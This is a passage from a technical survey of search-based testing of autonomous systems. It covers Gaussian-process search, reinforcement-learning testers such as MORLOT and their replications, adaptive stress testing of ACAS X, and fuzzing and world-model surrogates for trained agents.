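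Unlike simulated annealing, a Gaussian-process search has a built-in mechanism that favours leaving explored regions, because testing a region reduces the uncertainty there. Whether the search leaves depends on β. In the pedestrian example, suppose the search has thoroughly tested a region where the car always hits the pedestrian. The predicted gap there is 0 with almost no uncertainty, so the lower bound is about 0. An unexplored region still has the prior's gap of 5 metres and uncertainty of 2. With β = 2, its lower bound is 5 − 2 × 2 = 1, which is above 0, so the search stays where it is. With β = 3, the bound is 5 − 3 × 2 = −1, so the search moves to the unexplored region.

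BasinLens strongly favours staying near good inputs it has already found, because it uses a β of 0.35 and prefers variants of those inputs. In Shi and colleagues' retests on the 576-input grid, it selected only 27 distinct inputs, compared with 34 for GP-UCB and 46 for random search. They also report that on a second world model, DINO-WM, BasinLens tested an average of 4.9 of the highest-scoring inputs, compared with 3.2 for GP-UCB. That measure counts only inputs within a single connected group, so it shows how deeply a search explored one region and would not have risen if the search had found a second.

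In *BEACON*, Yancosek and Baheri (2024) try to correct the narrow focus by combining the Gaussian process with CMA-ES, the evolutionary method that shifts a bell-shaped distribution towards the best results. They run the Gaussian-process search inside a box for a set number of tests, then centre the next box on the average of the best tests, extending it one standard deviation either side. They report that the combination finds a higher percentage of failures than Gaussian-process search alone, with far fewer simulations than CMA-ES. A higher percentage of failures does not necessarily mean more kinds of failure. If the best tests lie in two separate regions, the next box will be centred between them and may cover neither properly.

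Parashar and colleagues reward coverage directly. Their method clusters past tests and shortlists inputs that are far from every cluster or on the border between two. It keeps the inputs that a surrogate and a less demanding stand-in system together predict will fail, then spreads each batch of tests across them. On nuPlan, a version without the exploration step kept sampling the same failures.

They also tested a real four-legged robot, using a simulation as the stand-in. The inputs were three commanded velocities, and a test failed if the robot's average tracking error exceeded 0.7. A Gaussian process should work well with so few parameters. Over 30 tests, the first ten of them random, BAMS found failures in about 50% and the coverage-aware method in about 60%. The experiment was repeated only twice, so this is not a clear difference. But about 20% of the coverage-aware method's tests had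 errors of 1.0 or more, while BAMS's failures clustered just above the threshold and none were that severe.

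## Reinforcement learning against driving software

Gaussian-process search works poorly when the input has many parameters. A test in which another car keeps reacting to the system under test has thousands, because the car's next action must be chosen at every moment of the drive. Reinforcement learning makes these choices one at a time while the test is running. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Ul Haq, Shin and Briand, 2022) reported that its method, MORLOT, made a driving model violate far more requirements than random search did. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment and found that random search did as well as MORLOT.

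### Testing as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning divides a test into time steps. The state describes the situation at one step, for example the positions and speeds of the car and the pedestrian. The action is what the tester changes next, such as making the pedestrian walk faster. After each action, the tester receives a reward, a number that is higher when the system under test is closer to failure. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest total reward. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process.

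In an example from Ul Haq and colleagues, a policy might make the road wet, thicken the fog and let the car in front pull away, so that the car under test detects an empty road and speeds up. The policy then makes the car in front brake hard. A genetic algorithm could evolve the same list of changes, but it would have to fix the moment of braking before the run began, whereas a policy can time the braking during the run according to the gap between the cars.

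MORLOT chooses among 17 actions at each step, and a run can last 2,500 steps, so there are more than 10³⁰⁷⁶ possible runs. But it gets a reward to learn from at each step, whereas the earlier methods get only one score per run. This works only for requirements where a meaningful reward can be calculated before the run ends, which isn't possible for all of them.

### Q-learning and deep Q-networks

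Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is the highest entry in that state's row. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction. The discount factor γ sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later.

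Suppose the entry for braking is 10, braking earns a reward of 2, and the highest entry for the next state is 20. With γ = 0.9, the target is 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. With α = 0.1, the entry rises from 10 to 11. MORLOT used α = 0.01, which would raise it only to 10.1. At that rate, an entry takes 69 visits to get halfway to a fixed target, so Q-learning depends on returning to the same states many times.

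The algorithm takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest table entry. MORLOT lowered ε from 1 to 0.1 over the first 48 minutes of a four-hour budget and kept it there, so its early runs were close to random search.

A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network, which takes the state as a list of numbers and outputs a value for every action. Similar states tend to get similar values, so experience with a gap of 10.0 metres carries over to a gap of 10.1 metres. The program stores past steps in a buffer and trains the network on random batches of them, so it can learn from the same step many times. It calculates the targets with a second copy of the network, which it updates only occasionally so that the targets don't shift with every correction.

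### MORLOT and the missing collisions

MORLOT tested TransFuser, a 2021 driving model that was then the highest-ranked public entry on the CARLA simulator's leaderboard. TransFuser drove three short routes: a straight road, a left turn and a right turn. MORLOT controlled the car in front, a pedestrian, the weather and the light, searching for violations of six requirements: stay in lane, avoid the car in front, avoid the pedestrian, avoid fixed objects such as signs, arrive on time, and obey the traffic rules.

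MORLOT kept a separate Q-table for each requirement. At each step, it used the table for the unviolated requirement whose latest reward was highest, on the assumption that this one was closest to being violated. For collisions, the reward was 1 divided by the vehicle's distance to the other object, or 1,000,000 if the two collided.

A simulation took about five minutes, so four hours allowed roughly 48 runs. Ul Haq and colleagues repeated each search ten times per route. MORLOT made TransFuser hit the car in front in all ten repeats on the straight road and the left turn, and in two on the right turn. Random search and two evolutionary methods, MOSA and FITEST, caused no such collision in any repeat. The evolutionary methods didn't beat random search on any route, and MOSA did significantly worse on the right turn. Both evolutionary methods had to evolve complete lists of changes covering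 up to 2,500 steps, and with a population of six, 48 runs allowed only eight generations.

Giamattei and colleagues repeated the comparison between MORLOT and random search with 20 searches per method on each route, a total of 720 hours of testing. In the published code they found an initially undocumented setting that changes how the program detects violations. With its default value, random search ignored the simulator's collision sensors and registered a collision only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero. When two cars touched, this distance often stayed slightly above zero, so the program missed the collision. MORLOT avoided the problem because its code set the distance to zero whenever a sensor reported a collision, so the original study in effect used different oracles for the two methods.

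The table gives the average number of violations per four-hour search.

| Route | MORLOT | Random search, using sensors | Random search, ignoring sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

Once random search used the sensors, it did not differ significantly from MORLOT in how many requirements it violated or how soon. On the left turn, its average number of collisions with the car in front rose from 0 to 9.20, compared with 9.60 for MORLOT. MOSA and FITEST had also recorded no such collisions, so the setting probably affected them too, but Giamattei and colleagues didn't rerun them.

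### Why the Q-tables learned so little

Ul Haq and colleagues describe rounding MORLOT's states, for example by dividing the road into a grid and rounding speeds to one decimal place. Giamattei and colleagues found that MORLOT's code instead joined the exact values of 19 variables into one string, so two nearly identical situations counted as different states. The Q-tables grew almost in proportion to the number of steps, which means that MORLOT hardly ever returned to an earlier state. The tables contained no useful values for new states, so MORLOT did about as well as choosing at random.

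Rounding alone might not have solved this. In the published design, the weather, fog and light settings have 41 × 41 × 61 = 102,541 combinations, while 48 runs of 2,500 steps total 120,000 steps. Each run starts from the same settings and would reach only some of these combinations, but the positions and speeds of two cars and a pedestrian further multiply the number of possible states.

The other cause was the way MORLOT chose between its tables. The average reward was 12.1 for the car in front, 9.0 for the pedestrian, 6.8 for fixed objects, 1.7 for leaving the lane and 0.8 for arriving late. After MORLOT had found the easy collisions, fixed objects usually had the highest remaining reward, so it spent the rest of its budget trying to make TransFuser hit one, but none of the 60 searches succeeded. Mismatched scales had caused similar trouble with the gearbox requirement AT6a.

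Some of the other rewards were no better. The reward for breaking traffic rules stayed at zero until a violation happened. The reward for arriving late started at its maximum and fell as TransFuser drove on, almost regardless of what MORLOT did.

### A deep Q-network on the same routes

Giamattei and colleagues then tried to remove both causes. They kept only the requirement to avoid the car in front and compared a deep Q-network with Q-learning and random search, again running 20 four-hour searches per route. Q-learning still did no better than random search. The deep Q-network found about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight road and the right turn, but significantly fewer on the left turn.

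For the first 50 minutes, while ε was falling, the deep Q-network's results followed those of random search, so a tester limited to ten five-minute runs would have gained nothing from using it. It did better only after that, but on the straight road it still reached its first collision about an hour earlier on average than the other two methods.

On the left turn, the network did learn to increase its reward, but by steering the front car back towards TransFuser, which reduced the distance between them without causing many collisions. The network receives a reward for being close at every step, but a reward for a collision only once, and collisions are rare.

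MORLOT's settings illustrate how the small reward for staying close can outweigh the large one for a collision. With γ = 0.9, an average reward of 12.1 per step for staying close is worth 12.1/(1 − 0.9) = 121 in total. A collision reward of 1,000,000 that lies n steps ahead is worth 1,000,000 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 121 once n exceeds about 86. In runs of up to 2,500 steps, a collision can easily be further off than that. The deep Q-network may have used a different discount, but any discount well below 1 has the same effect over a long enough run.

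Random search also had an advantage on the left turn. Only four of the 17 actions affect the front car's throttle or steering, and random choices tend to cancel out, so the front car drives roughly straight. On this route, it then hits an obstacle at the start of the bend and blocks TransFuser's lane. The averages from the replication suggest that, with 48 runs per search, random search caused a collision with the front car in about 19% of runs on the left turn, 3% on the straight road and 1% on the right turn. The deep Q-network therefore did better than random search on the two routes where collisions were rare, much as simulated annealing did better on the harder control problems.

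The extra collisions probably added little coverage, because TransFuser crashed for the same reason on all three routes. It couldn't avoid a car that had stopped partly in its lane. On the straight road and the right turn, the deep Q-network had mostly learned to drive the front car into obstacles on the right, which left the car's rear sticking out into the lane.

Giamattei and colleagues suggest several improvements. The reward could be the probability of a collision, which takes speed and direction into account as well as distance. The state could use positions relative to TransFuser, so that experience from one part of the road applies to another. Each action could also last for several steps, or be a whole manoeuvre such as a lane change, so that its effect shows up before the next decision.

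### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly instead of estimating the value of each action first. The policy is usually a neural network whose weights, θ, determine the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s. The simplest of these methods is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. It carries out a complete run with the current policy and then updates the weights:

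θ ← θ + αG Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

G is the run's total reward, and the sum covers every step t. The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction to move the weights to make the chosen action more likely. A run with a high reward makes all of its actions more likely, including those that didn't affect the result. The effects of these irrelevant actions cancel out only over many runs.

In a simple case, the policy makes a series of yes-or-no decisions, each with even odds and its own weight. A run ends in a crash only if several particular decisions all go the right way, and the other decisions have no effect. The reward is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and a fraction P of runs end in a crash.

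Each crash contributes ½ to the update of every weight, in the direction of the decision taken. These contributions always have the same direction for the decisions that matter, so they average P/2 per run. For irrelevant decisions, the direction is random, and the contributions average zero with a standard deviation of √P/2. Averaging over n runs divides this standard deviation by √n, so it takes n = 100/P runs to reduce it to a tenth of the useful contribution.

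If seven decisions matter, the probability P that a random run crashes is 1/128. Random search would then find its first crash after 128 runs on average, while a single clean REINFORCE update takes 12,800. With a pass-or-fail reward, REINFORCE can't be expected to find a first failure sooner than random search, because it has nothing to learn from until a run fails.

In practice, testers accept noisier updates and reward near misses as well as crashes. They also often subtract the reward expected in the current state from the reward received, so an action gets credit only for doing better than expected. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) used this correction in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* with TRPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. They still needed a batch size of 4,000 because smaller batches made the results too variable.

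### Adaptive stress testing

A search that rewards every collision can return useless ones. Almost any car will crash if an oncoming driver swerves into its lane at the last moment. Adaptive stress testing therefore looks for the most likely path to a failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, express this as choosing disturbances x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on that maximise

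p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …

among all the runs that end in failure. A disturbance is anything random in the environment, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's turn, and p comes from a model of how often each one occurs.

Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of rewards, so the reward at each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. At the end, the run receives a bonus for a failure, or a penalty equal to the distance by which it missed one. Suppose one path to a collision has three disturbances with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, and another has three with probabilities of 0.2 each. The products of the probabilities are 0.025 and 0.008, and the sums of their logarithms are −3.7 and −4.8. The first path therefore scores higher, although it contains the least likely single disturbance.

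Once the search has found a failure, it only looks for a more likely path to failure, so a single search isn't designed for coverage. The result also depends on the probability model. If the model underestimates how often pilots turn sharply, the search will underestimate the likelihood of failures caused by sharp turns.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They counted a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, as a failure. They had only a compiled program whose internal state they could not see, so no policy could take that state as input. They searched instead over random seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random number generator. Each seed fixes the pilots' random manoeuvres for one step, and replaying the same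 list of seeds returns the simulation to the same point.

They chose the seeds by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices it has tried:

1. Starting from the beginning of the encounter, follow the seed with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N/n). Q is the average total reward after choosing that seed, N is the number of visits to this point, and n is the number of times the search has tried the seed.
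2. Add a new random seed at a point whenever the number of seeds there is below 0.5 × N^0.85. This allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits.
3. On reaching a point outside the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Use the run's rewards to update Q for every choice made inside the tree.

The second term in step 1 rewards exploration. Lee and colleagues set c to 100. After 100 visits, a seed tried four times gets a bonus of 107, and one tried 25 times gets 43.

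They searched 100 two-aircraft encounters with 2,000 simulations each and found near collisions in 18. In one, an aircraft received an instruction to climb while it was above the other aircraft. During the five seconds the pilot took to respond, the two crossed in altitude, so the climb brought them back together. In three-aircraft encounters, the search found near collisions in 25 of 100. Some of these showed a fault the developers already knew about, in which all three aircraft received conflicting messages and none of them moved out of the way.

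Random sampling found no near collisions in the same computing time. However, it was a weaker baseline than the random search in the driving experiments, because it drew the pilots' manoeuvres from a model of normal flying. Drawing them evenly from the whole range would have produced sharp turns and steep dives far more often. It might also have produced some near collisions, though ones less likely to occur in normal flying.

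The method can also compare two systems by running both in parallel and rewarding failures that only one of them has. In 2,700 encounters, Lee and colleagues found ten in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, did not. A search for encounters in which only TCAS failed found 22. Each comparison took about eight million paired simulations, which is feasible only when a simulation takes a tiny fraction of a second. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) adopts the method for testing ships.

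### Tree search against a learned policy

Koren and colleagues extended adaptive stress testing to driving. A car driven by simple rules approached a pedestrian crossing, and the search controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's sensors. A run without a collision lost at least 10,000 points, so even an unlikely collision scored higher than a likely near miss. They compared tree search with their policy-gradient method and counted the simulation steps each needed.

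| Scenario | Tree search, average of single runs | Tree search, as published | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting near the lane | 4.91 million | 491 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian, starting further back | 18,500 | 1.85 million | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians | 16.1 million | 1.61 billion | 1.0 million |

The paper concludes that the policy gradient needs less than 1% of the steps that tree search does. This is wrong for the second scenario, where the published numbers give 43%. The published tree-search numbers are also averages over 100 runs multiplied by 100, to represent the steps needed for confidence in the result, while the policy-gradient numbers are not multiplied. Without that factor, the policy gradient needed about a sixth as many steps as tree search in the first scenario and a sixteenth as many in the third, but 43 times as many in the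 second.

The two columns also measure slightly different things. The tree-search count stops at the first collision, while the policy-gradient count continues until the policy has settled on a likely collision. Koren and colleagues didn't include random sampling, which might well have found a collision quickly in the second scenario, because the pedestrian's ordinary walk already leads into the car's path.

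In all three scenarios, the policy gradient found collisions that were more likely than those tree search found. Part of its advantage came from choosing the disturbances directly, whereas tree search chose random seeds and so could not set unnecessary sensor errors to zero. With those errors left out of the calculation, the policy gradient's rewards were still higher, at −62, −1.7 and −52 against −71, −15 and −104 for tree search.

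This method takes too many steps to be practical with slow simulators. At 100 steps per run, 800,000 steps are 8,000 runs, which would take four weeks at five minutes per run, the run time in the MORLOT experiment.

### What the reward asks for

Later experiments suggest that the reward matters at least as much as the learning algorithm. Humeniuk and colleagues, whose work on starting conditions is covered in the section on genetic algorithms, also compared ways of controlling the other car during the test. At each of up to 40 steps, the other car could change lane, speed up, slow down or carry on. Each method was limited to 4,000 evaluations. As before, collisions that left too little room to react counted as invalid.

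On both driving controllers, a genetic algorithm that evolved fixed sequences of manoeuvres found more valid failures than random search. It also beat a deep Q-network that earned the same reward for every collision, valid or not. A deep Q-network with a bonus of 30 for a valid collision and a penalty for an invalid one did better than the genetic algorithm. Humeniuk and colleagues also tried PPO and SAC, two algorithms that train the policy directly, but they did worse than the deep Q-network. (The controllers had themselves learned to drive by reinforcement learning; see "Guided and random testing of trained agents".)

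The difficulty of the scenario also affects how the methods compare. In *MARL-OT* (2025), random search and a genetic algorithm each caused safety violations in under 1% of tests in three fairly safe traffic scenarios, while the reinforcement-learning methods found violations steadily. Where several vehicles had to merge into a narrower road, random search caused violations in 5.4% of tests. The genetic algorithm also improved, because its first generation already contained violations to build on.

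Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles*, studied how to combine several requirements, which had been a problem for MORLOT. They tested Interfuser, another driving model, on six roads in CARLA. They aimed to violate several requirements in the same run, for example by making the car stop short of its destination and come too close to another vehicle. One method averaged the rewards with equal weights and trained an ordinary deep Q-network. The other, envelope Q-learning, drew new weights at the start of each run and included them in the network's input, so that one network learned to handle many different weightings of the goals.

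In a pilot study, Envelope Q-learning and the fixed average both significantly outperformed random search, and Wu and colleagues left random search out of the main experiment. The two methods were often about equally effective. Envelope Q-learning tended to produce more violations and consistently covered a wider range of scenarios, while the fixed average produced more severe violations. This resembles the trade-off between exploration and exploitation in other searches, since changing the goal from run to run spreads the search out, while a fixed goal leads it back to the same severe failures.

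### When training pays for itself

Suppose random search finds failures in a share p of its tests, and a policy trained on T tests finds them in a larger share q. If failures seen during training don't count, the policy needs pT/(q − p) tests after training to find as many failures as random search would with the same total number of tests. If the policy doubles the failure rate, that is T tests, as many as it used for training.

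*Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026) reports a much larger gain. In a small simulated trial, a trained deep Q-network reached at least one situation worth reviewing in 99.83% of evaluation runs, against 5.17% for random sampling. These situations aren't necessarily failures, and the percentages exclude the training runs. At these rates, if training took 10,000 runs, the network would catch up with random sampling after about 546 more. A tester who needed only one such situation would find it by random sampling in about 19 runs on average.

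Failures found during training usually do count, as they did in the experiments on TransFuser. Exploration then loses little, because it is random search anyway, and the main risk is that the policy learns something worse than random behaviour, as it did on the left turn. Training doesn't always take thousands of runs, either. CRLFal, the reinforcement-learning tool in the ARCH-COMP competition, falsified the gearbox requirement AT1 after about 30 simulations. (Policies can also learn to write prompts, which "Searching for failures of language models" covers.)

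Training is also more worthwhile when what the policy has learned is reused. Ul Haq and colleagues propose keeping the Q-tables for later versions of the same driving software, but they haven't tested this. Humeniuk and colleagues spent 3,000 of their 4,000 evaluations on training and the last 1,000 on replaying the recorded manoeuvres from new starting conditions. They found 60% to 70% more valid failures this way than by spending all 4,000 on the policy. If the policy produced failures at a steady rate, the replays produced them more than three times as fast. Some of that gain comes from the replays' wider range of starting positions, speeds and lanes, which the policy never had during training.

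## Guided and random testing of trained agents

A tester can choose only the starting situation and then let the system run, rather than intervening during the test as the reinforcement-learning methods do. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) introduced a tool of the same name that tests trained agents this way. A trained agent is a program that has learned to make a series of decisions, for example by trial and error or by copying human drivers. The tool is a fuzzer, which means it looks for faults by making random changes to earlier inputs. It favours starting situations that lead to unfamiliar behaviour, and Pang and colleagues reported that this helped it find more failures. A later replication found that favouring these situations usually made no difference or did harm.

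### How MDPFuzz chooses its tests

In the CARLA driving simulator, a starting situation consists of the positions and angles of 100 vehicles, including the agent's own. The score is the total reward the agent earns during the run, and a low reward suggests that it came close to failure. The search works as follows:

1. Draw random starting situations, run the agent from each, and put them in a pool.
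2. Measure the sensitivity of each situation by running the agent again from a slightly altered copy. Sensitivity is the change in reward divided by the size of the alteration.
3. Pick a situation from the pool with a probability proportional to its sensitivity, mutate it (change it at random), and run the agent from the result.
4. If the run fails, record the failure. If it passes, add the mutated situation to the pool when its reward is lower than its parent's or when the run is novel. Measure the sensitivity of each addition, then go back to step 3.

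Suppose an alteration of size 0.2 lowers one situation's reward from 50 to 44 and another's from 50 to 49. Their sensitivities are 30 and 5, so the search picks the first six times as often. The search exploits by keeping situations with lower rewards and explores by keeping novel ones.

To judge novelty, MDPFuzz estimates how densely its earlier runs fill the region around the new one. It treats a run as a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and assumes that each state depends only on the one before it. The density of the run is then

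p(s₀) × p(s₀, s₁)/p(s₀) × p(s₁, s₂)/p(s₁) × …

Two models supply these values, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. Each is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions. If p(s₀) is 0.5, p(s₀, s₁) is 0.2, p(s₁) is 0.4 and p(s₁, s₂) is 0.016, the density of the run is 0.5 × (0.2/0.5) × (0.016/0.4) = 0.008. This is below the usual threshold of 0.01, so MDPFuzz keeps the situation and updates the models. In an illustration by Pang and colleagues, the update raises the density of such a run from 0.008 to 0.048, so similar runs no longer count as novel.

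Over long runs, the product is very sensitive to small changes in the ratios. If each ratio is about 0.9, a run of 300 steps has a density of roughly 10⁻¹⁴, and if each is about 1.1, the density is roughly 10¹². Small errors in the mixtures can therefore change whether a run counts as novel.

### The replicability study

In the original experiments, MDPFuzz found an average of 81 to 162 failures in 12 hours on each of five agents. A version without novelty guidance found fewer. Pang and colleagues did not compare MDPFuzz with random search.

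Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, first ran the published code, with and without repairs, on four of the original testing problems. They then rewrote the tool from its description and added random search and three agents, which balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and drive a taxi around a grid. Each method had 5,000 tests, including those the fuzzers used to fill their starting pools. They ran each search five times, or three times in CARLA.

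With the repaired code and equal time, the version without novelty guidance found more failures than MDPFuzz on three of the four problems, while MDPFuzz found more in CARLA. With the rewritten code and equal numbers of tests, the version without novelty guidance found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz on all seven agents. It found 175% more on ACAS Xu, a neural-network system for avoiding aircraft collisions, and 33% more in CARLA. Both fuzzers beat random search on six of the seven agents, so mutating sensitive situations and keeping those with low rewards seems to help. All three methods did about equally well on the spacecraft.

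One bug probably explains part of the original result. In a task where three agents must reach landmarks without colliding, the program stored references to starting situations instead of copies, so the stored situations changed during each run and the pool filled up with the ends of runs. The program also created the altered copies needed to measure sensitivity but never ran them. With these bugs, MDPFuzz found more failures than the unguided version, as Pang and colleagues had reported, but it found fewer after both were repaired. Another bug, in the program for a two-legged walking robot, made about a fifth of mutations change nothing, but repairing it did not affect the comparison.

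In the rewritten program, the density model also more than doubled the total running time for every agent except the one in CARLA, where the simulation itself is slow. In the equal-time experiment, the unguided version usually needed less than six hours to run as many tests as MDPFuzz ran in twelve. The published code had an unguided version only for the walking robot, and even that version calculated the densities without using them. If Pang and colleagues made their other comparisons in the same way, their unguided version spent time calculating densities it didn't need, which would have hidden its speed advantage.

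Computing time can't explain the results with 5,000 tests each, because slow methods get as many tests as fast ones. The density model apparently wouldn't have helped even if it took no time. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried three novelty thresholds and 20 combinations of the model's other two settings, and none made a consistent difference. They noticed that most densities were either close to zero or practically infinite, as tends to happen when hundreds of ratios are multiplied. A search guided by novelty also accepts situations that the agent handles easily, just as adding the novelty score to NSGA-II led that search to use tests on safe inputs.

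### Other kinds of guidance

The replication tested one measure of novelty and counted failures rather than kinds of failure. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared several other measures over 12 hours, with five runs each. To exclude impossible situations, they counted a crash only if a second, more reliable agent completed the same task. They grouped the CARLA crashes into kinds by clustering the records of the runs.

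| Method | Crashes, car on a hill | Crashes, walking robot | Crashes, CARLA | Kinds of crash, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz, updated version | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |

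CureFuzz treats a run as novel if a neural network predicts it badly. SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if it resembles previous ones. G-Model trains a generator to produce situations with unusual endings. The updated MDPFuzz ran 81% as many tests on the walking robot as random search did, so it probably ran without the slow density model.

In CARLA, CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz and G-Model all found more kinds of crash than random search, and SeqDivFuzz did so with half as many crashes. Only G-Model's lead is reasonably clear, because the other two methods' results varied widely between runs. MDPFuzz found the most crashes but the fewest kinds. But on the walking robot, random search found 15.8 kinds, while the three novelty-seeking methods found 2.0 each. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discarded so many situations that they ran out of them before the time was up.

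In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) measured how soon a search finds its first failure. They chose agents that failed in under 0.3% of random tests and repeated each search 20 times.

| Method | Pole on a cart | Spacecraft | Car on a hill | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
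| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

Rewards explain much of the pattern. With the pole, every passing run earns exactly 500, so the score can't guide a search from passing runs towards failures. The spacecraft earns low rewards in some situations where it lands safely, which draws a search away from the failures. This may also be why fuzzing did no better than random search on the spacecraft in the replication. For the car, low rewards surround the failure region and guide a search towards it.

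MDPFuzz's 96 tests for the car exclude the 2,000 passing situations it received beforehand. With those included, it needed about 2,100 tests, roughly as many as random search. 2,000 random tests of this agent would include a failure about 67% of the time. For the humanoid, Lin and colleagues turned the density model off because it took 553 seconds to analyse a single test, which takes about 0.3 seconds to run.

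Prior Random Testing, the paper's own method, does not use past scores. It spreads the tests evenly but begins with the situations a person expects to be hardest, such as a cart that starts as far from the centre as the tests allow, with the pole already tilting. It needed the fewest tests on three of the four agents. As with the corner method for control systems, the advantage comes mostly from knowing in advance which situations are likely to cause failures.

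### Predicting failures with a world model

A fuzzer has to run the agent on every situation it considers. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, avoided this with INDAGO, a tool that trains a classifier on the agent's training log, which records whether the agent failed in each situation. INDAGO then searches for situations where the classifier predicts failure and runs the agent only on those. Bartlett, Liem and Panichella (2025), in *The Pursuit of Diversity*, added a second score, the distance from situations already selected. The program calculates this distance from the inputs, so it requires no extra tests. The number of distinct failures found rose by up to 83% for a self-driving car and 40% for a parking agent.

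Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, replaced the classifier with a world model, which predicts how a run will unfold. INDAGO's classifier ignores the step-by-step records in the training log, but DreamTest learns from them. Given a new situation, it predicts the agent's next action and the resulting state, and repeats this until the predicted run ends. At each step, it also estimates the chance that the run ends there and the chance that such an ending is a failure. If a run has a 20% chance of ending at step one, 40% at step two and 40% at step three, and the chances of failure at those steps are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the score is

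0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.42.

DreamTest averages this over several predicted runs, and a high score marks a situation worth testing.

Xu and colleagues compared surrogates on a parking agent, a humanoid robot and DonkeyCar, a simulated car that steers by camera. Three search algorithms used each surrogate where possible:

- Ranking scores 3,000 candidates and selects the best.
- The genetic algorithm starts from failures in the training log and evolves them towards higher scores.
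- Hill climbing starts from one recorded failure and repeatedly changes the features that most affect its score.

Every search proposed 50 situations, which the experimenters then ran in the real simulator. The table gives the average number of new failures over ten repeats. An ensemble averages the scores of ten separately trained models.

| Agent | Surrogate | Ranking | Genetic algorithm | Hill climbing |
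|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | DreamTest, ensemble | 6.6 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
| Parking | DreamTest, one model | 4.6 | 9.7 | 10.2 |
| Parking | INDAGO's classifier, one model | 2.0 | 5.4 | 4.8 |
| Humanoid | DreamTest, ensemble | 21.5 | 21.4 | 19.9 |
| Humanoid | DreamTest, one model | 12.7 | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| Humanoid | INDAGO's classifier, one model | 11.6 | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| DonkeyCar | DreamTest, ensemble | 12.2 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
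| DonkeyCar | DreamTest, one model | 7.7 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| DonkeyCar | INDAGO's classifier, one model | 4.2 | 0.4 | 5.7 |

On the parking agent, the surrogate and the search algorithm mattered about equally. Replacing one classifier with one world model roughly doubled the number of failures found under every search, and so did replacing ranking with hill climbing. On the humanoid, the choice of search made little difference to the ensemble. A single world model was hardly better than a single classifier, and averaging ten world models brought a larger gain. On DonkeyCar, the search mattered more than the surrogate. The DreamTest ensemble found three times as many new failures with ranking as with the genetic algorithm, and about twice as many as an ensemble of classifiers when both used ranking.

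The better surrogate helped more consistently, but a poorly suited search method could cancel its advantage. On the parking agent, for example, an ensemble of INDAGO's classifiers with the genetic algorithm found 11.2 new failures, more than the DreamTest ensemble found with ranking. Testers have to choose a search method before seeing these results, so the best result for each agent overstates what they can expect.

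DreamTest's accuracy may have caused its poor result with the genetic algorithm on DonkeyCar. About 37 of the 50 tests failed, but 33 of those were exact copies of failures in the training log. Xu and colleagues suggest that the surrogate predicted the failure region around each starting road so accurately that the search never left it. The new failures covered 1.1 kinds of behaviour on average, compared with 4.8 for ranking.

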